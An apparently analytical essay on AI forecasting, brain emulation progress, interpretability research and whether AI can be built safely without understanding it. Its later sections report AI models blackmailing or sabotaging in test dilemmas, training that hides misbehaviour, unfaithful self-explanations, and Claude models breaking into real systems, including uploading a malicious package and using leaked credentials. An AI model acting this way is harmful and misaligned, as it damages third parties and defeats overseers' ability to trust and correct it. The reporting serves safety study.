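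Belief in modules explains Yudkowsky's doubts well, but it can't explain why others neglected networks. Bostrom thought the brain might use only two or three learning rules, and he still set backpropagation aside. The reasoning from brains to machines also had a gap, because even if evolution had to build human modules one at a time, training might produce specialised parts in a network without anyone designing them. The family-tree network of 1986 had already developed such parts on a tiny scale.

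### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, who developed temporal difference learning, blamed researchers' habit of building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. He argued that this helps at first, but that general methods that exploit more computing power later overtake it. Saphra and colleagues quote his remark that "massively more computation" becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project lasts. A researcher who needs results within three years may therefore be right to add knowledge by hand, even if the approach fails over fifteen.

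Speech recognition fits this account closely, since Newell's group had asked for more knowledge to be built into the systems and a simple statistical model won. Translation fits too. According to Saphra and colleagues, researchers often used grammar to improve systems that had little training text, and Google tried the promising ideas at full scale. The statistical system that Google replaced in 2016 was still essentially a table of phrases.

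TD-Gammon fits Sutton's account less well, because hand-designed features lifted it from intermediate to master level. Halevy and colleagues are a bigger problem for the account. They had given up on hand-written rules and worked for a company with plenty of text and computers, yet they still advised against the kind of representation that networks learn. A forecaster who applied Sutton's lesson in 2009 would have favoured learning over hand-coding, but would not have known which kind of learning to favour. Sutton also chose his examples after he knew how they had turned out, so he would have left out a general method that used a lot of computing power and achieved little.

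### A design people could inspect

People who worried about safety wanted a design they could understand, so they had another reason to dislike neural networks. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a man asks Yudkowsky whether he uses them, and Yudkowsky replies, "I think emphatically not."

This preference may have affected his forecasts. People who spend years on one approach tend to follow its progress closely and notice mainly the failures of its rivals. But there is no direct evidence that this happened here, and the worry about safety should have had the opposite effect, because someone who fears machines that nobody understands has a particular reason to watch whether they are getting better.

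The explanation also covers very few people. Most engineers working on speech, vision and translation neglected networks without giving any thought to superintelligence.

### What evolution seemed to cost

Yudkowsky considered evolution a very inefficient way to design things because it involves no planning. A change is kept only if it helps immediately, whereas a human engineer can add several parts at once that are useless on their own. In 2008 he thought that evolving an AI might require simulating "a quintillion planets". Anyone who regarded training a network as another search without insight would have expected it to need a similarly enormous amount of computation.

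Like the analogy of the blindfolded man, that comparison leaves out the feedback from backpropagation, which natural selection lacks. Anyone could have calculated in 1986 how much difference this feedback makes. To find the slope of the error by trial, the builders of a network with 60 million weights would have to change one weight at a time and run the network about 60 million times. Backpropagation finds all the slopes with about as much computation as three runs, which is about 20 million times less, and its advantage grows with the size of the network.

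Even search without gradients can work better than expected. Pollack and Blair noted that picking 4,000 good weights at random was hopeless, but as their backgammon players improved, winning challengers became easier to find among small variations on the current champion. Backgammon suits this kind of learning unusually well, so the result is only weak evidence about harder problems.

It is unclear how many people relied on the comparison with evolution. Yudkowsky had more confidence in evolution than in neural networks, so the amount of resources evolution needed probably led him to think insight was worth waiting for, more than it led him to reject networks.

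### Mistake or hindsight?

In the 1990s it was reasonable to think that large neural networks were unlikely to lead to AI. The networks of the time were tiny, other methods did as well or better, and nobody had answered the technical objections.

By 2009 forecasters had good reason to expect that human-level AI, whenever it came, would learn most of its knowledge from data. Speech recognition, translation and Banko and Brill's curves all supported this, and CYC was a discouraging example of coding knowledge by hand. Writers who still presented the choice as either copying a brain or designing a mind by hand had overlooked published results.

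It was much harder to foresee that the learning would happen in neural networks. The rising curves came from word counts and simple classifiers, so anyone who extended them in 2009 would probably have expected those methods to succeed. The curves could also look discouraging, because each equal improvement required doubling the amount of text. Nothing published by then showed that a program trained to predict text would also learn to write software or solve mathematical problems. Legg came closest to foreseeing the rise of networks, but much of his confidence rested on brain research that contributed little to it. One successful forecaster among many doesn't prove that the evidence favoured his view.

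The evidence changed quickly after that. In 2011, a year after Schmidhuber's group published its digit-recognition result, Microsoft researchers replaced the bell curves in a speech recogniser with a deep network, and its word error rate on recorded telephone calls fell from 27.4 to 18.5 percent. A forecaster who had given large networks a one-in-five chance in 2009 should have raised that estimate well before the image-recognition contest in late 2012.

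Giving very large neural networks almost no chance was a mistake even by the standards of 2009. People who did so treated the poor results of very small networks as evidence about very large ones, even though many of them also predicted that computers would soon be thousands of times faster.

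## How far has brain emulation got?

By December 2026 nobody had emulated the brain of any animal, not even a worm with about 300 neurons. The field had still made a lot of progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which divided the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation. Scanning is far cheaper than it was, and people have run networks with as many simulated neurons as a human brain. The main obstacle has been interpretation, which means working out how each scanned part behaves.

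Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. They want recordings from living brains as well as scans, because images of dead tissue reveal little about how readily a neuron fires or how strongly a synapse acts.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | What the best models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
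| Roundworm | About 300 | All of it, in several animals | Zigzag crawling towards food |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | All of it, in both sexes | Responses to sugar and dust, walking to a smell |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 percent of the brain | Activity in pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Rough activity patterns, with guessed wiring |

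### Forty years with the worm's wiring

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. In 1986 the biologist John White and his colleagues published a map of its nervous system, showing about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from cell to cell. The project took 15 years. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so they traced the nerve fibres by hand with coloured pens.

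Computing power was never the obstacle to simulating the worm. Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, wrote in an essay for Asimov Press that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. People started modelling the worm's crawling in 1991, and in 2011 a group of volunteers and scientists launched OpenWorm to simulate the whole animal. Its virtual worm could crawl, but it could not sense anything because signals ran only from the nerves to the body. Byrnes cited the worm as one example of why copying a brain without understanding it would fail.

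The map showed where the synapses were but not their strength. It was also a composite of five worms, and later work found that 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

It also didn't describe the cells. In most worm neurons, voltage seems to rise and fall smoothly rather than in all-or-nothing spikes, in a way that depends on the mix of ion channels in each cell's membrane. Measuring this requires cutting open an immobilised worm and attaching an electrode to one cell at a time, which researchers have done for only a few cell types. OpenWorm's builders had to borrow many values from similar channels in other species.

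Some chemical signals also bypass the wiring. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can spread between cells and act for seconds to hours. In 2023 a team used light to activate neurons one by one while watching the others, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of this chemical signalling. Zanichelli and colleagues write that, as of 2025, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides.

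Recording every neuron at once would help modellers estimate what they can't measure directly. But the best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm held still and fewer than a third in one that moves freely. A crawling worm swings its head nearly twice the head's width every second, and no tracking software can follow every shape its body makes. Schons cites these difficulties in reply to critics who treat the lack of a worm emulation as proof that emulation is hopeless. The reply is fair, but it also means that the smallest and best-mapped nervous system remained short of data for four decades.

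The most advanced worm model in 2026 was BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024. It simulates 136 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, inside a virtual body with 96 muscles. The team checked its cell models against electrode recordings for five neurons and grouped the rest with similar cells. It then adjusted the synapses until activity in the simulated neurons rose and fell together much as it does in real ones. The virtual worm senses food and zigzags towards it, but it can't learn. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of "a specific behavioral regime", not of the worm's complete nervous system.

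### What a fly's wiring can do on its own

In October 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The same month Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model built on an earlier version of the map. They gave every neuron the same simple rule. Its voltage V roughly follows

τ dV/dt = V₀ − V + w Σ n

where V₀ is the resting voltage and τ sets how quickly the voltage returns to it. The sum runs over the neurons that have just fired, and n is the number of synapses from each one, positive if that neuron excites its targets and negative if it inhibits them. When V passes a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. A single constant, w, converts the number of synapses into strength everywhere in the brain.

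This is about the simplest neuron model that still produces spikes. Even so, when Shiu's team activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the network to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model also predicted which other neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. The model did not include learning, hunger or hormones, and most of the simulated brain stayed inactive.

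In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The video showed a fly walking, cleaning itself and eating. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains why neuroscientists objected. The brain model only chose among commands such as "go forward" and "groom", and controllers, already trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs. The video would have looked much the same if a short script had made the fly groom when there was dust and feed when there was sugar. Eon Systems' more careful write-up, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), acknowledged that the team had chosen some of the links between brain and body by hand and that the visual activity in the video was "somewhat decorative". Even Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, rejected the claim in *No, a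 Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*.

A convincing video proves little about brain emulation, as an experiment from August 2026 shows. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked like a real fly. A worm has no legs, so the realistic walking must have come from the training.

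Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a better test, with a control, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a newer map of a fly's brain and its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They kept Shiu's published settings and did no training. Smells set the firing of the smell neurons, and a fixed rule turned the output of the leg neurons into steps. In nine virtual arenas with walls and obstacles, the simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources. When the team shuffled the connections but kept the number and type of connections each neuron had, the simulated fly reached 18 percent. A random walk at the same speed reached about 7 percent.

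The specific wiring of a fly's brain matters a great deal, and a very simple model of the brain's parts is enough to get useful results from it. This is the best evidence so far for Hanson's side of the argument.

The same team also tested 15 pathways whose functions biologists already knew, using pass criteria set beforehand. Seven passed outright, four passed only with some addition or qualification, and four failed. Two of the seven, both steering pathways, would turn the simulated body the wrong way. The map contains only chemical synapses, so the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive the jumping muscle's nerve cell until Minnick and colleagues added a gap junction, a direct electrical connection, by hand. A smell activates 5 to 10 percent of the cells in a region that real flies use for memory, but in the model any smell activated 68 percent, and they stayed active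 after the smell had gone. The team got a realistic response by cutting the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original value.

### Blue Brain and the mammals

The best-known attempt to simulate a mammal's brain, the Blue Brain Project, began long before anyone had such a map. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started it in Lausanne in 2005, using an IBM supercomputer. He planned to begin with a small column of rat cortex and work up to whole brains. In 2009 he told an audience in Oxford that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years.

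In 2015 the project published a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with some 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team had measured a sample of cells and connections and used statistical rules to fill in the rest. The model reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue. Larger models followed, but the project closed at the end of 2024 without a working model of a whole mouse or human brain. A successor institute took over its software and data. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to found, had ended a year earlier after spending about 600 million euros. It had moved away from his original plan after hundreds of neuroscientists protested.

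*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) argues that Blue Brain did things in the wrong order. Much of what it produced was modelling infrastructure, while measurements that could determine the models' settings remained scarce. That seems right, but the problem would have been hard to fix in 2005, when the tools for gathering such measurements barely existed.

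Data on mammal brains are now slowly arriving. In 2025 a consortium published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It had also recorded activity in the same tissue while the mouse was alive, which makes the dataset much more useful for modelling. But software found the synapses, and people have so far checked only a small fraction of the neurons. In a similar block of human cortex, they have fully checked 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

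Simulations have gone well beyond these data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, although MRI can't show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026), a hobbyist's project, simulates all 166,700 neurons in a male fly's nervous system faster than real time on a home graphics card.

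But the price of computing has fallen more slowly than the roadmap's optimistic trend implied. On that trend, by 2019 a million dollars would have bought the 10¹⁸ operations per second needed for a level 4 model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts a widely used AI chip at 6.7×10¹³ operations per second for this kind of work. A level 4 model would therefore need about 15,000 such chips, which would cost more than $350 million at roughly $25,000 each. The later date of 2042 may prove more accurate.

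### Machine learning as a tool for emulation

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent projects on small animals cost around $100 per neuron. Much of the saving comes from using neural networks to trace nerve fibres through stacks of images, which White's team did with pens.

These programs still break one neuron into several pieces or join two separate neurons, and a person has to find and correct the errors. That takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for checking. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. It predicts whether joining two fragments would give something shaped like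 a real neuron, and it cuts the human work about 80-fold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the checking would cost roughly $90–260 million.

The non-profit E11 Bio is trying to make neurons easier to trace by giving each one its own combination of coloured proteins. Other researchers swell the tissue with a water-absorbing gel, so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses and dyes can show which molecules are present. Schons estimates in the Asimov Press essay that, with these advances, a first map of a mouse brain might cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars.

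Kording and colleagues also want to use machine learning for interpretation. They would image synapses and cells in molecular detail, measure how the same ones respond to stimulation, and train a model to predict the response from the image. They could then apply the model to tissue whose activity nobody has recorded. They compare the plan to AlphaFold, but say that nobody has yet collected comparable training data for neurons. Under this plan, process understanding would replace some of the component understanding that the original argument relied on.

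Some projects go further and predict brain activity without modelling the brain's components. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, the resulting models are simulations, not emulations. One group trained networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moment of activity, and the predictions held for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. Error fell steadily with more data, as it does for language models, and extending the trend suggests that useful predictions over two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and on doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help anyone understand brains, according to The Transmitter's *Future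 of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026).

### Is it enough to understand the parts?

The failures with the worm don't refute Hanson's claim that understanding the parts is enough, because nobody has yet measured the worm's parts completely. Researchers lacked data on the strength of its synapses, the channels in its cells and the effects of its neuropeptides, which are all facts about parts. The escape neuron in the fly model also failed because the model left out a part, the gap junction.

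The fly's sense of smell fits Hanson's argument less well. One class of synapse was far too strong in the model, and nothing in the wiring map showed this. The team knew something was wrong because other biologists had measured how many memory cells respond in a living fly. With a less familiar circuit, it might not have noticed. Kording and colleagues argue more generally, as Byrnes had warned, that when a model gives wrong results, its builders may be unable to tell whether they lack measurements, have the wrong kind of model or have left out too much detail.

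But the team only needed to know what share of cells respond to a smell, which doesn't require a theory of how flies form memories. Hanson's claim therefore holds in a weaker form. Emulation may not require a theory of intelligence, but it does seem to require many recordings of how circuits behave, as well as a scan and a good model of each cell. Those recordings would be very hard to get from a human brain.

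Learning makes emulation harder still. Most existing models keep every synapse at a fixed strength, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. To model learning, researchers need to know how synapses change over hours and days, but the imaging methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them on the same synapse twice. Byrnes writes in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* that many receptors also set off chains of chemical reactions inside a cell, and that these reactions can change almost anything about the cell over almost any length of time.

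Work on the worm could still test Hanson's claim that a brain can be copied without being understood. In 2023 the neuroscientist Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically activating the worm's neurons and measuring how each one responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model built from those measurements behaved like a worm, Hanson would have been right about at least one animal. If the measurements were complete and the model still failed, his claim would be much harder to defend.

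### When do advocates expect it now?

Schons's 2026 essay for Asimov Press gives the most specific dates. He thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a young zebrafish is possible within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, with the mouse coming ten years later and the human 20 to 50 years later. Neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date for a human emulation that is later than even his pessimistic one.

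Schons's date for emulating a human brain is close to the mid-century date that Sandberg and Bostrom gave in 2008, which assumed that level 5 would be detailed enough. Zanichelli and colleagues consulted Sandberg among other experts, but in their summary they recommend what to work on next and give no date. No result so far in worms or flies contradicts Hanson's older estimate of roughly a century.

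Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be a generic brain without any particular person's memories or skills. It would also fall short of the emulations Hanson has in mind, because his economy of copied workers depends on copying people who already know how to do a job.

Few advocates still seem to expect emulation to arrive before human-level AI. Bostrom had stopped expecting this by 2014. Schons became interested in emulation because he hoped it would make AI safer, but he says he is less sure of this now that AI is developing so fast. He also doubts that AI will shorten his timetable by much, because software cannot eliminate the time needed to prepare and image tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and that even with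 help from superintelligent AI, a first human emulation would probably take a year or more.

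## Were the warnings about building without understanding borne out?

Yudkowsky doubted that people could build an AI without understanding it, and he warned in 2008 that if they did, they would have no grounds for expecting it to do good. This warning combines the claim that builders can't tell in advance how such a system will behave with the claim that it may behave terribly. By December 2026 there was a lot of evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to judge, partly because language models picked up more human decency from their training text than Yudkowsky had allowed for.

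### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can read every weight in a trained network and record what every unit does, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Working out what the numbers mean is hard, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In one image-recognition network, for example, a unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues got round this problem in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by studying a stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of most of the model's units using 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, which the researchers identified by reading the text that activates them. They then followed one prompt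 at a time through the stand-in and recorded which features strengthened or weakened which others, using a procedure described in the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Finally, they suppressed or swapped some features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as they expected.

For example, the model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

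Researchers found that a language model adds 36 and 59 by running two calculations side by side. One estimates that the sum is somewhere near 92. The other gets the last digit exactly, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer the model gives. Like the calculators in Yudkowsky's parable, the model contains a table of sums, but only for one-digit numbers, and training combined it with an estimate in a way no programmer had planned.

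When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The features active inside it didn't match that description. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. So a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can sound sensible and still be wrong.

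The same last-digit feature was also active in text with no obvious connection to arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict that a period starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959, which dates the volume to 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model changed the year to 1998. They could explain how the model did the addition, but not yet how it recognises that a journal reference requires it.

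In about half of the poems they examined, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a possible rhyming word in a language model before it began the line. When they inserted a different word at that point in 25 poems, the model ended its line with the new word 70 percent of the time. One might have expected a model that learns to predict one token at a time to improvise until it needed a rhyme.

### How much can researchers explain?

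These examples are the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The stand-in doesn't match the original model exactly, and the researchers can't interpret the difference. It also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so the method can't show why the model draws on one word and not another. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, repeated the procedure on one simple mechanism. It concluded that the method finds real structure but might break a computation into different pieces from the ones the model uses.

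Some researchers are much more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early examples and that people can now understand most individual units, even in models with trillions of weights. The last layer of a well-known image network had seemed almost impossible to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, he found that at least 99 percent of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports a related result from Goodfire, that removing the weakest 92 percent of unit activations in one type of language model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for those companies' private designs, and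 that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate bad behaviour before it happens. Knowing when each unit is active, like having a good description of every neuron in a fly, is still a long way from being able to do that.

Meanwhile, two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making a full explanation of models their main goal. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where they could measure progress by experiment. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One of his reasons was urgency, because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them by reading it may miss more. Another was that models had already misbehaved in ways that needed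 investigation.

### Which training carries over?

Builders would not need an explanation of the mechanism if they could reliably predict behaviour from training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on this. The researchers tested models in fictional dilemmas where an AI agent could get what it wanted by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22 percent of trials. The researchers then gave it various kinds of extra training.

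| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

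Most people would have tried the first approach, but it hardly helped. The conversations in the last row resemble the test much less, since the person has to make the decision and the AI only gives advice. Yet they worked as well as a set of text 28 times as large that was written to resemble the test, and they also improved the model's results on a broader set of checks. Kutasov and colleagues called the result surprising.

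Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model can score well on a test and still misbehave in other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than later models did. The researchers warn that such training can hide a problem without removing much of it.

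In December 2026 Lindsey was gloomier overall. He wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its builders intend, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier result, since some training carries over to new situations and some does not. Researchers mostly find out which by trying it. They have a growing stock of methods that work, much as the Wright brothers had a table of wing shapes, but they cannot fully test a model in the conditions it will face, as the Wrights could test a wing in air.

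### Four break-ins

The most serious evidence comes from accidents during security tests. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, and it later found a fourth incident. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. They had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly left the connection open.

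In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

At first Anthropic largely accepted that reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew this explanation in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) describes how investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own. The copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly drawn that conclusion only three times, or about 1 percent of the time. The investigators also replayed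 the moment before the model committed to the upload. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when told unambiguously that a system was live, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of replays.

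The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and wrongly decided it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most replays it carried on.

Anthropic's predicament was very close to the one Yudkowsky described. It had the weights, the training data and complete records of what the models did, but it got no warning from its tests before release, had to revise its first explanation, and could not find a single root cause afterwards. Its interpretability tools gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state. Ordinary software also surprises its programmers, but they can usually trace the fault to particular lines of code and show that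 a correction removes it.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for catastrophe. The models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, coordinated with other models or hid what they had done. They were also running without Anthropic's product safeguards, and a properly isolated test would have prevented all four incidents. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about that improvement because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly this time, that the situation was simulated.

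### Human values without a human brain

Advocates of emulation answered worries about safety by arguing that a copy of a decent person should be decent, even if nobody knows how the person's brain produces decency. Advocates of other routes seemed to lack such an answer, because an AI designed or trained from scratch would start with no human values, and somebody would have to work out how to put them in.

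Training on human text changed this. A model that predicts what people write has to learn a great deal about what they consider kind, rude, fair or criminal, just as it has to learn about hamburgers and chairs. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because the company expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, went further in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), calling most current models "pretty well aligned". He wrote that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would want after fuller reflection, he would probably choose Claude. He was judging his employer's model, but he also wrote that future models worried him very much.

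Some people now use language models for purposes that once seemed to need an upload. *Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes training a personal model to emulate its user's values and preferences, so that it can extend what the user does without replacing them. The training requires examples of the user's choices and writing rather than a brain scan.

A language model only partly resembles an emulation. An emulation would copy one person, whereas a language model learns to imitate many characters, including fictional robots, and further training has to bring out one of them. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 resorted to blackmail largely because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so when it had to act by itself, it fell back on what it had read about AIs, much of it science fiction. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other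 than Claude. Training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) compared the values Claude expressed in 300,000 conversations and found that the character can also vary.

An emulation would also share a person's internal workings, which would give people a reason to trust it in situations nobody had tested. In the terms of the 2008 roadmap, a language model's decency is a simulation, meaning that it reproduces outward behavior but not necessarily the workings behind it. The addition study is a small example of the difference, since the model explained a sum much as a person would but had done it another way.

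Even so, the 2008 warning was too strong on this point, because people who train a model on human writing have some reason to expect it to behave decently in familiar situations.

### Is testing enough?

Yudkowsky has not softened his view. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that intelligence is understandable in principle but that nobody understands today's models, which companies "grow" rather than design. They compare the field today to alchemy before chemistry.

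They give several reasons to think a chemistry of intelligence is possible. People once wrongly believed that physics and chemistry could not explain life. Much the same genes built the brains that chipped handaxes and the brains that invented nuclear reactors, which suggests a common pattern rather than a separate trick for each task. (In 2002 Yudkowsky had put more emphasis on the mind's many specialised parts.) Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, so a stable process must be producing it. Researchers already have exact answers to some questions that once sounded purely philosophical, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another.

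These arguments show that something is there to be understood, but not that the explanation would be short enough for a person to use. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a large language model may have no short and complete description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread across a thousand places. Gyges suspects that the only correct explanation of a highly optimised system may be the whole system. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people learned what fire is, even though a philosopher watching a log burn could never have predicted each ember.

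Their example of an AI that people do understand is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers could say what every part of the code was for. They couldn't predict its moves, since that would have required playing as well as it did, but they knew it would always try to win at chess and never do anything else. Builders of language models can't give a comparable guarantee about what their models will try to do.

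Researchers who test and train models can answer that people rarely have such guarantees and manage without them. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing exactly how they work at the molecular level, as Gyges notes, because trials show what the drugs do. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues measure how often a model misbehaves, change the training, and measure again in situations the training didn't cover. Nanda and colleagues want to judge interpretability itself by experiments of this kind. Anthropic took the same approach after the break-ins, adding a test with a misconfigured exercise and more training against biased reasoning.

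A drug trial works because its patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, and because the drug acts the same way in a trial as outside it. Neither condition can be safely assumed for language models. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, and Mythos 5's behaviour depended partly on whether it classified its surroundings as simulated or real. Relying on trials also requires that people can survive failures and learn from them, as they could with the four break-ins. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a system so powerful that nobody could correct it after its first serious failure, and no test on weaker models can settle whether they are right.

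## When does it help that only one part needs to be understood?

Several early writers used the difficulty of understanding intelligence to predict which route would succeed first. At its simplest, their argument was that a route that requires people to understand only one thing, such as how brain cells respond to signals, should succeed before routes that require them to understand a whole mind. Hanson made a more careful version of this argument for emulation. People make a similar argument today when they say that AI needs only one more ingredient.

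Needing to understand only one part makes a route faster when understanding is the last requirement to be met. Understanding usually comes slowly, which is why the argument is appealing, but every route also needs things like computers, instruments and data, and any of these can come later.

### The slowest input sets the date

A simple model makes the reasoning easier to check. Call everything that a route needs an input. A route is ready when its last input is ready, and the first human-level AI comes from whichever route is ready first:

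T = min over routes r of (max over inputs i of t(r, i))

t(r, i) is the year in which input i becomes good enough for route r. For each route, "max" gives the latest of these years, and "min" then gives the year of the earliest route. An input's year can differ between routes because emulating a brain and training a network need different amounts of computing.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes emulation as needing both a brain scan and a working model of neurons. Even a perfect version of one is useless without the other.

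The table applies the model to four routes, with made-up dates that a forecaster might have written down in 2000.

| Route | When each input is ready | When the route is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation, if it needs a brain-wide theory | Computers 2035, cell models 2050, scanning 2060, theory 2080 | 2080 |
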